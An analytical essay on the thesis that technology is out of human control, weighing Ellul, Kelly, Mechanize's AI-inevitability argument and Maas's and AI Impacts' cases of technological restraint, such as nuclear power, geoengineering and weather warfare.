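# Have technologies escaped human control? The record of restraint and what it implies for AI

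## What it means for a technology to be out of control

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops by its own logic, beyond effective human choice. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the term for every view that technology has somehow slipped out of human control, and found such views in writers from Thomas Carlyle in the nineteenth century to Kurt Vonnegut in the twentieth. The idea is still common. According to Technology and Society's May 2026 essay *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, nearly every influential American who speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) describes it as at some level out of control. Academic specialists mostly take the opposite view, that societies shape their technologies.

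Both sides can cite history. In 1974 an international group of molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments on DNA because they feared for human life. According to Winner, it was the first such moratorium in memory. The scientists had ended it by the following year, having decided that existing safeguards were adequate, and genetic engineering spread into medicine and farming. By contrast, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance writing in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts the United States' attempts to make rain as a weapon during the Vietnam War among the technologies that states abandoned, and credits treaties with ending them.

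"Out of control" covers several different claims about a technology, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another. It is therefore too simple to divide technologies into those people control and those they don't.

### Three versions of the thesis

As Winner notes, to control something ordinarily means either to have a dominating influence over it or to restrain it. According to the autonomous technology thesis, people can do neither with technology. The thesis has three versions.

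The inevitability claim is that someone will build whatever is useful and possible to build. Participants in the DNA debate made this kind of argument when they warned that high-school chemistry students might soon be able to do the dangerous experiments, regardless of what the professionals agreed.

The irreversibility claim is that no society can withdraw a technology once it is in wide use. A country that runs its hospitals, kitchens and factories on electricity has to keep building power stations, and a proposal to stop will seem absurd.

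The no-one-steers claim is that nobody's decisions set the direction of the technological system as a whole. Winner gives an example from a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland, took up the snowmobile to make herding faster. They did not choose the changes that followed. The herds shrank, families that could not afford snowmobiles sold their animals, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical.

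None of the three is quite the same as technological determinism, which in its strong form is the view that technology is the main force shaping society. People often combine determinism with the belief that technology is out of control. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner describes a "naive" determinism in which technology develops solely from an internal dynamic and then shapes everything else. But a person could believe that the snowmobile remade Skolt society and also that the Skolts could have refused it.

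### What could count against each version

Taken literally, the inevitability claim covers every useful technology, so a single one that people could have built but chose not to build is enough to refute it. Few of its defenders will be much troubled by such a case, because they can narrow the claim. They can say of weather warfare, for example, that rainmaking was never much of a weapon and that they meant only the most useful technologies. This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test. Refuting it requires a case in which people gave up a large gain, and a measure of usefulness that does not depend on whether anyone adopted the technology. Without such a measure, defenders can dismiss any abandoned technology as useless simply because it was abandoned.

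Maas describes a similar circular argument in another essay, *No True Scotland*, about societies that took unusual technological paths. A determinist can dismiss the unusual technologies as frivolous, attribute them to local materials, or call them dead ends. If none of those replies works, the determinist can still object that the society was not a true technological civilization. That objection is circular, because if such civilizations are defined by the technologies they developed, they will all have developed the same ones. Any of these objections may be right about a particular case, but if a determinist can always fall back on one of them, no case could count against determinism.

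Weapons that nobody built are more easily forgotten than weapons that exist, and when a state gives up a technology, later observers tend to assume it saw that the technology would not work. Maas argues in a Verfassungsblog essay that people therefore underestimate how often restraint has happened. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need close study.

A researcher looking for restraint may also make the opposite mistake and see it in an engineering failure. The same Verfassungsblog essay attributes the decline of the early electric car in the United States to taste, because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Weak batteries explain the decline at least as well, and if limited range was the cause, the case is not evidence that societies choose their technologies.

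The claim that a technology is inevitable is also of little use without a date. The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up hand weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. Its arrival fits the claim, but a prediction that someone would eventually build it would have been useless to the weavers who lived before then. Because "someone will build it eventually" is compatible with any delay, it is weak evidence about whether a society can do without a technology for as long as the question matters.

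The irreversibility claim is easier to test. One widely used technology that people withdrew and never brought back is enough to refute it. Weather warfare does not qualify because it was never widely used, and neither does a technology that fell out of use because something better replaced it. But Winner reports that scholars of modernization have often made a broader claim, that the whole process is irreversible because industrial change has carried societies too far from traditional life to return. The withdrawal of one chemical or one kind of aircraft has no bearing on that broader claim.

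Evidence about single technologies is least useful against the claim that no one steers technology as a whole. Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist from whom Winner took the notion of autonomy, conceded that any one technique can run into barriers and claimed limitless progress only for techniques taken together. A long list of stopped technologies is therefore compatible with Ellul's view, because the engineers and the money may have moved on to other technologies. Evidence against his view would have to concern the larger pattern, such as a society that chose a direction for a whole field in advance and then got roughly what it had chosen.

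People might be able to steer technology even if no one does. Winner points out that people could have foreseen and limited many of the side effects they now call unintended, such as the rising noise of cities, but did not try. If that is right, technology does drift, but partly because of neglect. Cases of deliberate restraint then have some bearing on the claim that no one steers after all, because they are evidence about what people can do when they try.

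### Five questions for each case

Restraint is any deliberate slowing, restriction, redirection or rejection of a technology that someone had reason to pursue. This excludes the flying shuttle, since nobody was holding it back. The definition is broader than the one in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, which is a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. It also includes temporary measures and attempts to favour some technologies over others. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* defends one such policy, "differential" technology development, against the claim that the course of technology is already fixed. The usual aim is to speed up protective technologies and slow down hazardous ones.

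Whether a given episode of restraint counts against the autonomous technology thesis depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Did someone have a strong reason to go on? Giving up a thing that nobody wanted is no achievement. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and they stayed on the drawing board. But it is hard to name a military purpose that smaller bombs would not have served. The research group behind AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a strict test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. A company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits fails this test, because plain self-interest explains the decision. To refute the inevitability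 claim a weaker condition will do, namely that somebody with the means to go on also had a good reason to.

2. Did people decide, or did price alone? If a technology loses to a cheaper rival, the market has worked as a believer in inevitability would expect. The trouble is that cost and choice are often tangled. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, fell to worries about risk and to expense together, and governments affect prices themselves through safety rules, taxes and subsidies. Sometimes the answer is neither. Investors in England left mechanized sawmills alone for centuries because they believed, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them.

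3. Did use fall below the counterfactual? The counterfactual is what would have happened to the technology without the restraint, and it is easy to confuse with the level of use before the restraint began. Suppose that a country has 100 plants of some kind, would have had 300 twenty years later, and under a restriction has 180. The number of plants has risen, yet the restriction has prevented 120 of them. Equally, use may fall after a ban that had no effect, if demand was disappearing anyway. Since nobody can observe the counterfactual, researchers have to estimate it from earlier trends, from forecasts made at the time or from places without the restriction. Each method can mislead. Forecasts in particular often come from people with something to sell.

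4. Did the restraint hold? Restraint that ends with society adopting the technology later, in much the same form, is delay. The DNA moratorium was a delay, and a short one. Delay still has value if people use the time to make the technology safer or to prepare for it, but it does not show that anyone can refuse a technology for good. The answer is also always provisional, because a ban that holds today may turn out to have been a delay. Maas lists a ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan that lasted 250 years. Generations lived and died under it, and it ended all the same.

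5. Did the technology move elsewhere? Restraint in one place that shifts production or use to another is displacement. A region that bans a product and then imports it has changed where the factories stand and perhaps little else. Displacement can also occur between developers. A common argument against holding back is that the careful leave the field to the less scrupulous, in which case restraint might make matters worse. Displacement is seldom total, though, and it is the total across all places that has to be compared with the counterfactual.

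The first three questions bear mainly on the inevitability claim, and the fourth on irreversibility where the technology was already widely used. Displacement matters to both claims because a technology that has only moved elsewhere has been neither prevented nor withdrawn.

### Control and wise control

A society can deliberately steer a technology and still steer it badly. In the Soviet Union, a committee ended OGAS, a project for a computer network that Maas describes as an early internet. If the network would have served Soviet citizens well, the committee decided poorly, but its decision did stop the project. The autonomous technology thesis is only about control, so a foolish ban that holds is as much evidence against it as a sensible one. A good outcome can also come about by luck rather than control, as when a harmful product disappears because a cheaper one happens to be harmless.

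Control is wise if it leaves people better off than the alternatives would have. Judging this means weighing the harms avoided against the benefits lost, and informed people can disagree about both long after they agree that a ban worked. Showing that a restriction was a mistake therefore doesn't show that it was impossible, though people who dislike a restriction sometimes make that inference.

A reasonable test of control is whether people could change a technology's course in the way they meant to. They need not foresee every consequence. Winner quotes the Athenian statesman Solon on the danger in all action, since nobody can tell at the start how a thing will end. If control required complete foresight, nobody would ever have controlled any technology, and the thesis that technologies have escaped human control would be true only because the standard was absurd. The people in control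 may also be a small group. Winner observes that a relative few make technological choices that bind the many, and a herder who had no say in such a choice will reasonably experience the result as out of control, even though somebody was in charge.

### The four cases

Nuclear power is the best case for asking whether choice or cost stopped a technology. Genetically modified crops met resistance in Europe but not everywhere, so they show whether a regional ban does more than move a technology elsewhere. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, bears on whether restraint depends on having a substitute that does the same job at a tolerable cost. Supersonic flight over land, which causes a loud boom on the ground below, tests whether a ban lasts once engineers have improved the technology.

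Governments slowed or restricted all four technologies, so these cases cannot show how common restraint is, only whether it happens despite serious incentives against it and under what conditions it holds.

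## The case that technology cannot be stopped

Writers who believe that technology cannot be stopped know that governments have restricted some technologies, but they argue that a restriction succeeds only when the technology was inefficient anyway, only for a while, or only when people have an alternative. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American writer Kevin Kelly and the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, each base an argument on one of these claims.

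### Why the more efficient method wins

The most thorough argument is in Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Its subject is "technique", Ellul's word for any standardized procedure that gets a result in the most efficient way. Technique includes machines, but also propaganda, police work and the organization of a factory.

Ellul thinks that technology was once under human control. Until the eighteenth century, people chose their tools for many reasons besides efficiency, and a Roman who disliked the Empire could live as a hermit. That freedom disappeared once people began to judge methods by efficiency alone. When engineers have calculated that one method outperforms its rivals, preferring it is no more a personal choice than judging that 4 is greater than 3. Under this "automatism", as Ellul calls it, a person still announces the decision,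 but a machine could make it just as well.

Ellul argues that people who calculate correctly but still refuse a technique will lose to those who adopt it. A country under attack from propaganda, he says, can defend itself only with propaganda of its own, not with education or religion. Anyone who keeps to traditional or moral methods will be defeated, and those who win will do so by giving up the freedom they were defending. This argument from competition is stronger than the one from calculation because it would hold even if everybody disliked the technique. But it applies best to techniques that give their users power over others, and a country that goes without a faster airliner does not obviously suffer defeat.

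People sometimes abandon methods that work well. Manufacturers who had gathered production into giant plants later tried to disperse it, and others gave up the highest possible output for a steadier one. In Ellul's view, both groups were still pursuing efficiency. They had found the old method less efficient from another point of view, so they improved it. Capitalist firms are a harder case because they sometimes buy the patents on new machines to keep the machines out of use. Ellul accepts this and predicts that technical progress will crush capitalism as a result. Seventy years later this has not happened, though he gave no date.

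Ellul argues that governments cannot break the pattern either. In his view, a state that intervenes in a technical matter for sentimental or theoretical reasons will achieve nothing or do harm, and one that intervenes for reasons of political technique merely combines one technique with another. This argument is flawed because it fits any regulation. If a government closed an industry to prevent deaths and the deaths stopped, Ellul could say that the government had found a more efficient way of keeping people alive. Efficiency, like usefulness, needs an independent measure, such as the cost of a unit of electricity.

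### Growth that moves around obstacles

Ellul claims limitless progress only for techniques taken together, and he bases the claim on the way they combine. He holds that technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible and tends to grow geometrically. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, for example, and twenty make 190. Inventions also create problems that only further inventions can solve. Kitchen waste-disposal units made housework easier but polluted the rivers, so engineers had to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. Ellul expects a real retreat only when an entire society collapses.

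On this view, stopping one technique only redirects technological growth. In 1972 the French physicist Louis Leprince-Ringuet worried about budget cuts to space and nuclear research, and asked what would become of the technological potential the cuts had released. Ellul later replied in *The Technological System* that when growth halts in one field, it resumes in another after a delay. In the United States, for example, research funding had stagnated in the later 1960s, and researchers turned to pollution and similar problems. Ellul saw this as growth in a new field, though it would have looked like a retreat to someone who followed only rockets.

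Ellul gives the clearest version of the claim that no one steers technology. He argues that the process needs no mind behind it and compares it to a market, which has its own laws although nobody designs it. Each technician works on a small, specific problem, and the results add up to a movement that no technician chose. "No one has a view of the whole," Ellul writes, and so no one can really direct it.

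Ellul is less fatalistic than this suggests. The last chapter of *The Technological Society* opens by calling it "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided", but in a foreword to the American edition, Ellul calls the book a forecast of what is probable and names three things that could prove it wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who see the threat and decide to assert their freedom.

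### How much of this Winner accepts

Winner takes Ellul seriously but does not commit himself to the thesis. The subtitle of *Autonomous Technology* calls technics out of control "a theme in political thought", and in the introduction Winner attributes the boldest claims to other people, such as the "radical critics" who regard technology as a source of domination that rules all modern thought and activity. He treats Ellul's conclusions conditionally, writing that if Ellul and several other writers are correct, scholars will have to do some of their political theory in a new way.

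Winner's explicit claims in the introduction are more modest: technology is a significant part of human life, most scholars of politics have neglected it, and the usual ways of thinking about it lead people astray. He again blames neglect, arguing that people accepted the disruptions of modern technology as inevitable simply because no one asked whether there were other possibilities. Taken by itself, this explanation implies that restraint will be rare because few people attempt it, not that those who try will fail.

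Winner also notes that the meaning of "technology" has broadened. In Webster's dictionary of 1909 it meant industrial science. By 1961 it meant all the means a people uses to provide itself with material goods, and Winner thinks even this is too narrow for current usage. The broader meaning makes the claim that technology cannot be stopped seem more plausible. Nobody could stop technology in the 1961 sense without stopping work altogether, but it doesn't follow that nobody could stop a particular pesticide.

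### Bans as postponements

Ellul gives examples but does not count cases. Kevin Kelly tried to count them in *What Technology Wants* (2010). Kelly had edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook for people who wanted to live with simpler tools, and had watched most of them move back to the cities, many to start companies. Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years. The count included only official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a culture, not technologies that people merely ignored.

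Kelly found about 40 cases. The bans on guns in Japan and on ships of exploration in Ming China each lasted three centuries, and the ban on silk spinning in Italy lasted two. Most bans were much shorter. The scribes' guild kept printing out of Paris for only 20 years. Some bans hardly worked even while they were in force. Pope Innocent II outlawed the crossbow in 1139, but it remained the dominant hand-held missile weapon of the high Middle Ages. Kelly concludes that "technologies can be postponed but not stopped."

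Kelly also plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and found that bans have been getting shorter as technology changes faster. But the chart includes only bans that have ended. A twelfth-century ban could have lasted 800 years and still appear on it, while a ban from 1980 could appear in Kelly's 2010 book only if it had ended within 30 years. The chart would therefore show some shortening even if modern bans lasted as long as medieval ones. It also cannot show that all bans end, because Kelly left out any that had not.

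Some of the durations are rough too. The book gives the Japanese gun ban three centuries, but *The Futility of Prohibition*, a version of the survey on Kelly's blog, The Technium, gives it one. Maas puts it at 250 years. The small total of forty bans in a thousand years may mean that bans are hard to sustain, or that governments seldom try them. Maas's list of candidate cases is about four times as long, probably in part because it includes technologies that states gave up without a formal prohibition.

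According to Kelly, most bans do not last much longer than it takes for an accepted technology to become obsolete. This is a larger concession than it seems, because a ban that lasts as long as the technology would have stayed in use has kept that technology out for good, even if something similar arrives later. Kelly is more careful in the blog version, where he says that a ban may delay "a specific version" of a technology.

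Kelly also argues that in a global market, a technology that one country bans "slips away to pool somewhere else". In 1299 officials in Florence forbade bankers to use Arabic numerals in their accounts, but the rest of Italy adopted them eagerly. When the book came out, the area under genetically modified crops was growing by 9 percent a year and the output of nuclear power by 2 percent, despite prohibitions in several countries. Neither technology had been ended, but these figures do not measure how much the prohibitions slowed their growth.

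Kelly allows one exception, the reduction of the world's nuclear warheads, and calls it the only worldwide relinquishment that seems to be working. Kelly overlooks the phase-out of CFCs here, although a few pages later Kelly mentions the damage that Freon, a brand of CFCs, did to the ozone layer. The Amish are a partial exception. They decide as a community which technologies to accept, and their numbers double every generation. Kelly admires them and thinks their discipline depends on having neighbours who do the same. But Kelly points out that they benefit from outsiders' inventions, so their way of life is no model for a whole world that wanted to stop.

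Kelly argues that bans fail so often because nobody understands a new technology well enough to know what to prohibit. A year after building the phonograph, Thomas Edison listed its possible uses and added recorded music almost as an afterthought. Harms are just as hard to foresee, and many appear only when a large number of people use the technology. Kelly therefore prefers to let people use new technologies and to watch the results closely. His argument is stronger against early bans than late ones, because ignorance no longer explains why a ban would fail once scientists have measured the harm.

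### The argument from repeated invention

Kelly's evidence is about what happens after a ban. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue instead from how inventions come about. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and say that barriers in its way "will only delay the inevitable".

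People who argue that technology cannot be stopped begin with the claim that technologies depend on one another. Nobody could build a telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses. In their view, nobody designed this order and nobody can rearrange it.

The next step in the argument is that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, the invention soon follows, often from several people at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that such multiple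 discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that single ones need special explanation. As a recent example, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Ellul had used the same kind of evidence. He writes that by 1939 research on splitting the atom had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. These coincidences show that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had decided against the telephone, Gray would have supplied one. But the examples of Hall, Whittle and Bell do not show whether a refusal that bound all inventors at once could stop a technology, because nobody was trying to stop aluminium, jet engines or telephones.

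Barnett and colleagues extend their argument from inventors to whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both civilizations had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, just as evolution produced the same camera-like eye separately in vertebrates and in the family of the octopus. Ellul would have disagreed about the Aztecs, because he argued in *The Technological Society* that technical change before the modern age depended on human decision as much as on effectiveness and was not inevitable. Proof that ancient societies chose freely among technologies would therefore refute this step of Barnett and colleagues' argument,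 but Ellul's could still hold.

The last step in the argument is economic incentive, which the authors apply to their own business. A worker with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. The authors argue that machines that replace people will therefore outcompete tools that assist them, and that a nation that declines to use advanced AI will fall behind. In their view, a company can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for someone else to do it. In reply, Drago sums up the message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them."

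### Substitutes and the true test

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear power nearly ended in the United States and that human cloning stopped everywhere, which seems to count against their argument. They reply that nuclear power was easy to constrain because people could still heat their homes with coal, oil, gas or hydroelectricity, which worked about as well for nearly the same price. They consider the true test of control to be a technology with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities". Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them.

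They add three older examples. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but failed to hold back Protestantism. Early in the nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. The printing example is the weakest, because the monarchs wanted to control what printers printed rather than do without the press.

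Cloning is harder to explain away because no other technology does quite the same thing. The paper concedes that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but estimates that cloning would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. It has been feasible for only about one generation, so nobody has lost very much by refusing it.

These answers narrow the claim considerably, from nearly all technologies and all choices to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and the authors accept that people may be able to delay or regulate even those. The narrower claim leaves room for a great deal of control over everything else. It also depends partly on what counts as a "substitute". Almost any technology has some alternative, if only going without, so the claim needs a standard for how good and how cheap the alternative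 must be.

### What the cases can confirm or refute

These arguments lead to six predictions about attempts at restraint.

1. Efficiency decides. If a technology lost ground, its cost or performance explains the loss, and political choice made no difference of its own. This is Ellul's automatism, and it supports the inevitability claim. Nuclear power would count against it if governments or voters turned down reactors that were cheaper than the alternatives, or made them expensive by choice.

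2. A ban in one place only moves the technology to another. If Kelly is right, the world grows about as many genetically modified crops as it would have grown without Europe's resistance. A total well below the counterfactual would refute this.

3. Restraint works only where a good substitute exists. In the case of CFCs, this means that governments acted because industry already had something to replace them with. Evidence that governments committed themselves first, and that the substitutes came afterwards, would count against it.

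4. Bans only postpone. Sooner or later the technology comes into use in much the same form, which is also what the irreversibility claim predicts for any technology that people have withdrawn from wide use. Supersonic flight over land is a test, because better engineering gives governments a reason to lift the ban. The prediction fails if the ban outlasts the improvement. If governments admit only aircraft that no longer make the loud boom, the ban has changed the technology as well as delaying it.

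5. Technology as a whole keeps growing, because money and engineers move on to something else. This is Ellul's no-one-steers claim, which the four cases may illustrate but can hardly refute.

6. No society can for long refuse a technology that offers a decisive advantage, meaning a military or economic gain so large that those who refrain fall behind those who do not. None of the four technologies clearly offered one, so the test of this prediction has to come from elsewhere, beginning with nuclear weapons.

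## The case that societies do steer technology

Kelly's survey counted only bans that had ended. Researchers on the other side of the dispute have instead looked for technologies that somebody wanted and could probably have built, but that nobody built. They have found many, though it is often unclear why nobody built a particular one.

### Technologies that nobody built

Maas compiled the longest list, of about 160 candidate cases, while working on AI governance at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It includes restraint chosen by one actor, agreed on by several, or imposed by outsiders. Maas rated how strong the restraint was in each case, called the ratings subjective, and put the unfinished list online for readers to comment on.

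Maas's Verfassungsblog essay sorts some of the cases into delays and abandonments, and gives six causes of delay. Inventors overlooked an easy improvement, or wrongly believed that the law forbade it. Local people disliked a technology, or a ruler banned it. Infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet force of intercontinental missiles. Earlier investments drew money and attention elsewhere. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because early funding and computer hardware favoured a rival approach. Only the ruler's ban is clearly restraint, because the other causes can delay a technology without anyone deciding that the world would be better off without it.

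Abandoned technologies come closer to the evidence the dispute requires, since somebody had at least proposed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The United States also gave up cruise missiles with nuclear ramjets, and Project Westford, which used half a billion copper needles in orbit to secure its radio communications. In France, conflicts of interest within the state elite ended work on the hovertrain. States also abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began.

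In Maas's account, some sponsors held back because they thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Others lost a bureaucratic fight. Worries about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seem to have been the main reason in only "a few cases".

Even so, Maas thinks the list is probably too short and so understates how common restraint was. People tend to forget weapons that nobody built, or to assume they would never have worked. Some states may also have considered a technology in secret and left no accessible record.

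Close study can also weaken a case. Maas credits treaties with ending American weather control after the Vietnam War. Zahar Koretsky's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, from Maastricht University, gives a different account of cloud seeding, the technique used for weather control. After a sustained public outcry, the US government quietly cut the funding, and by 2000 it was spending barely a million dollars a year. But small-scale seeding to prevent droughts carried on almost unaffected. The case is good evidence that a state can give up a military use of a technique, but not that it can get rid of the technique altogether.

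### Why the electric car lost

The early American electric car is a more doubtful case. Maas's essay attributes its decline to taste, while the usual rival explanation is that the car was inferior. *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) questions both. In 1900 petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the American industry, and ten years later petrol dominated. Taalbi and Nielsen examined more than 36,000 passenger car models made between 1895 and 1942. They report in Scientific American that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and that in the 1910s they could travel about 90 miles on a charge on average. Electric cars fell behind because too few places had electricity.

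The study also estimates that electric cars might have taken 68 to 79 percent of the market if the electricity grid had developed twenty years earlier, according to the introduction to *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker 2021). An economic history article from the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, says most economists would disagree and credit market forces with picking the best car.

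On either account, restraint had little to do with the electric car's failure. A car performs badly if its owner can't charge it, however good its battery. One way to check an entry on Maas's list is to ask whether the technology would have succeeded if everyone who objected to it had changed their minds. Even if drivers in 1910 had considered electric cars manly, most of the country would still have had nowhere to plug them in. By contrast, death dust might well have entered the arsenals if the three governments had wanted it.

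### Giving up a gain for the sake of others

AI Impacts tries to exclude such cases with a strict definition that counts only gains an actor gave up because of harms to others. For each of these "resisted technological temptations", it records how much value the actor gave up and why. It is interested in resistance caused by ethical concerns, risks to people with no recourse, and risks that the decision-maker does not believe in.

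The definition excludes many cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts Excalibur, an American plan for missile defence in space, on a separate list of cases where actors failed to pursue their own interests for other reasons. Maas counts Excalibur as restraint, citing risk and treaty commitments. The separate list also includes the slumps in AI research known as "AI winters". Maas includes a related case, the US military research agency's decision in the early 1990s to end a ten-year effort to build "machines that think". Neither project has settled these cases, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated anything on the separate list.

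AI Impacts has investigated three tempting technologies: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger, puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and small activist groups have blocked even modest experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but doing so would require experiments.

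Scientists' disapproval seems to have held back research on geoengineering. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, so researchers had evidently been interested all along. But if one editor could end the taboo, a similar norm may not last long either. It is also too early to say that anyone has refused to use geoengineering. It would work within months or years, and the costs of warming are not yet very high, so AI Impacts is not surprised that governments have waited.

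In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts points to the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research. A board takes the blame if volunteers die in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone holds it responsible for patients who die waiting because it blocked a good one. The same incentives could make restraint last in other fields, whether or not the restraint is wise.

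AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that the people who could have acted might not have gained much. Pfizer and Moderna, for example, would have sold roughly as many doses if their vaccines had come out two months earlier. The world stood to gain perhaps a trillion dollars, but any one actor's gain may have been closer to ten billion. This limits the cases as evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who argue from private and national incentives. They too would expect a technology to advance slowly if nobody could capture the gains from it.

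### Successes without a count of failures

Suppose close study confirmed all 160 of Maas's cases. The success rate would be 80 percent if people had tried to restrain 200 technologies, but 1 percent if they had tried to restrain 16,000. Maas's list leaves out the failures, so readers cannot work out the success rate from it. Kelly's list leaves out the successes, and combining the two would not help because Maas and Kelly were looking for different things.

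Failures of restraint are easy to find. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, for example, came to seem futile after decades of smuggling and ended by the 1840s, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). The same paper notes that very few technologies have ever promised to raise output tenfold. The nearest comparisons are the earliest farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. There are therefore hardly any examples of societies either succeeding or failing to restrain technologies this tempting.

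Maas's argument about forgotten cases does not solve this problem, because failures are forgotten too. An ignored petition against a new machine leaves even less trace than a cancelled missile. Some apparent successes are also false. The Soviet Union secretly continued its research on biological weapons, so an observer who trusted its public position would have wrongly recorded restraint. Nobody knows whether these errors are larger or smaller than the ones Maas describes, so the true rate of restraint could be higher or lower than people suppose.

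To estimate a rate of restraint, a researcher would have to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes, for instance by taking every technology that forecasters in 1960 expected to be valuable and finding out what became of each. The researcher would also have to decide whether to measure the rate among serious attempts at restraint or among all useful technologies. Restraint might succeed in half of all serious attempts and still affect only one useful technology in a thousand, because people seldom attempt it.

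AI Impacts wants to know when restraint works rather than how often, but answering that requires studying failures too. Public outcry preceded several of the successes, but if it preceded just as many failures, it doesn't explain why restraint worked. A list of successes can still refute the claim that restraint never happens, though one sound case would be enough.

### Resistance that changes a technology

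Both lists mostly treat a technology as something people either pursue or give up. In *Resistance to new technology*, the social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) argues that this misses the most common effect of resistance, which is to change the technology. The book compares nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology, mainly in Europe after 1945.

Bauer compares resistance to acute pain. Someone who feels a sharp pain in the ankle stops thinking about the destination, attends to the ankle, judges that something is wrong and walks differently. Someone unable to feel pain would keep walking and do lasting damage. In Bauer's account, resistance similarly draws developers' attention to a problem they had overlooked, conveys a judgment of their work, and leads them to change it. Like pain, it signals that there is a problem more reliably than it identifies the problem.

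The computers and power stations of one decade differ from those of the next, partly because engineers have had to adapt them to people who objected. Bauer criticizes researchers who overlook this by treating an invention as a fixed thing that more and more people adopt, so that resistance can only slow its spread. Governments adapt as well. Faced with similar public worries about biotechnology, Germany, Britain and the United States wrote different kinds of rules, some aimed at the product and others at the process of making it.

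People may also underestimate restraint because promoters credit themselves when a project succeeds. As Bauer puts it, "resistance takes the blame for failure, but not the credit for success." Lists of abandoned technologies also leave out those that became safer because people fought them.

Bauer says analogies are more or less fruitful, not true or false, and the analogy with pain is not itself evidence. It is hard to show that resistance caused a given change, because engineers improve their designs anyway. Bauer suggests comparing a project's plans at different stages and checking whether the changes correspond to particular protests. The results may be untidy, because similar resistance has led to different outcomes in different countries, depending on their laws and how developers responded.

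### Could the inevitability claim ever fail?

Drago's October 2025 essay *Technocalvinism* answers Mechanize more directly. Its title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God settled who would be saved before anyone was born. Both sides have a commercial interest in the future they argue for. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to serve individual users, while Mechanize wants to automate those users' jobs.

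Mechanize's founders cite similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish as evidence that societies converge on the same technologies. Drago replies that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport. The Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long but had no carts. Some historians explain the absence of wheeled transport by the lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

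The missing carts are good evidence against a fixed order of invention, but not evidence of control. No record suggests that anyone in Mexico considered carts and rejected them. Drago concludes that either civilizations can choose their technological priorities or the best technology for a job does not always appear, and the second could happen without anyone making a choice.

A believer in inevitability can point out that wheels are common in Mexico City today. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, because it amounts to saying that every technology will spread eventually. He also calls the narrower claim about decisive advantages unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that its advantage was not decisive.

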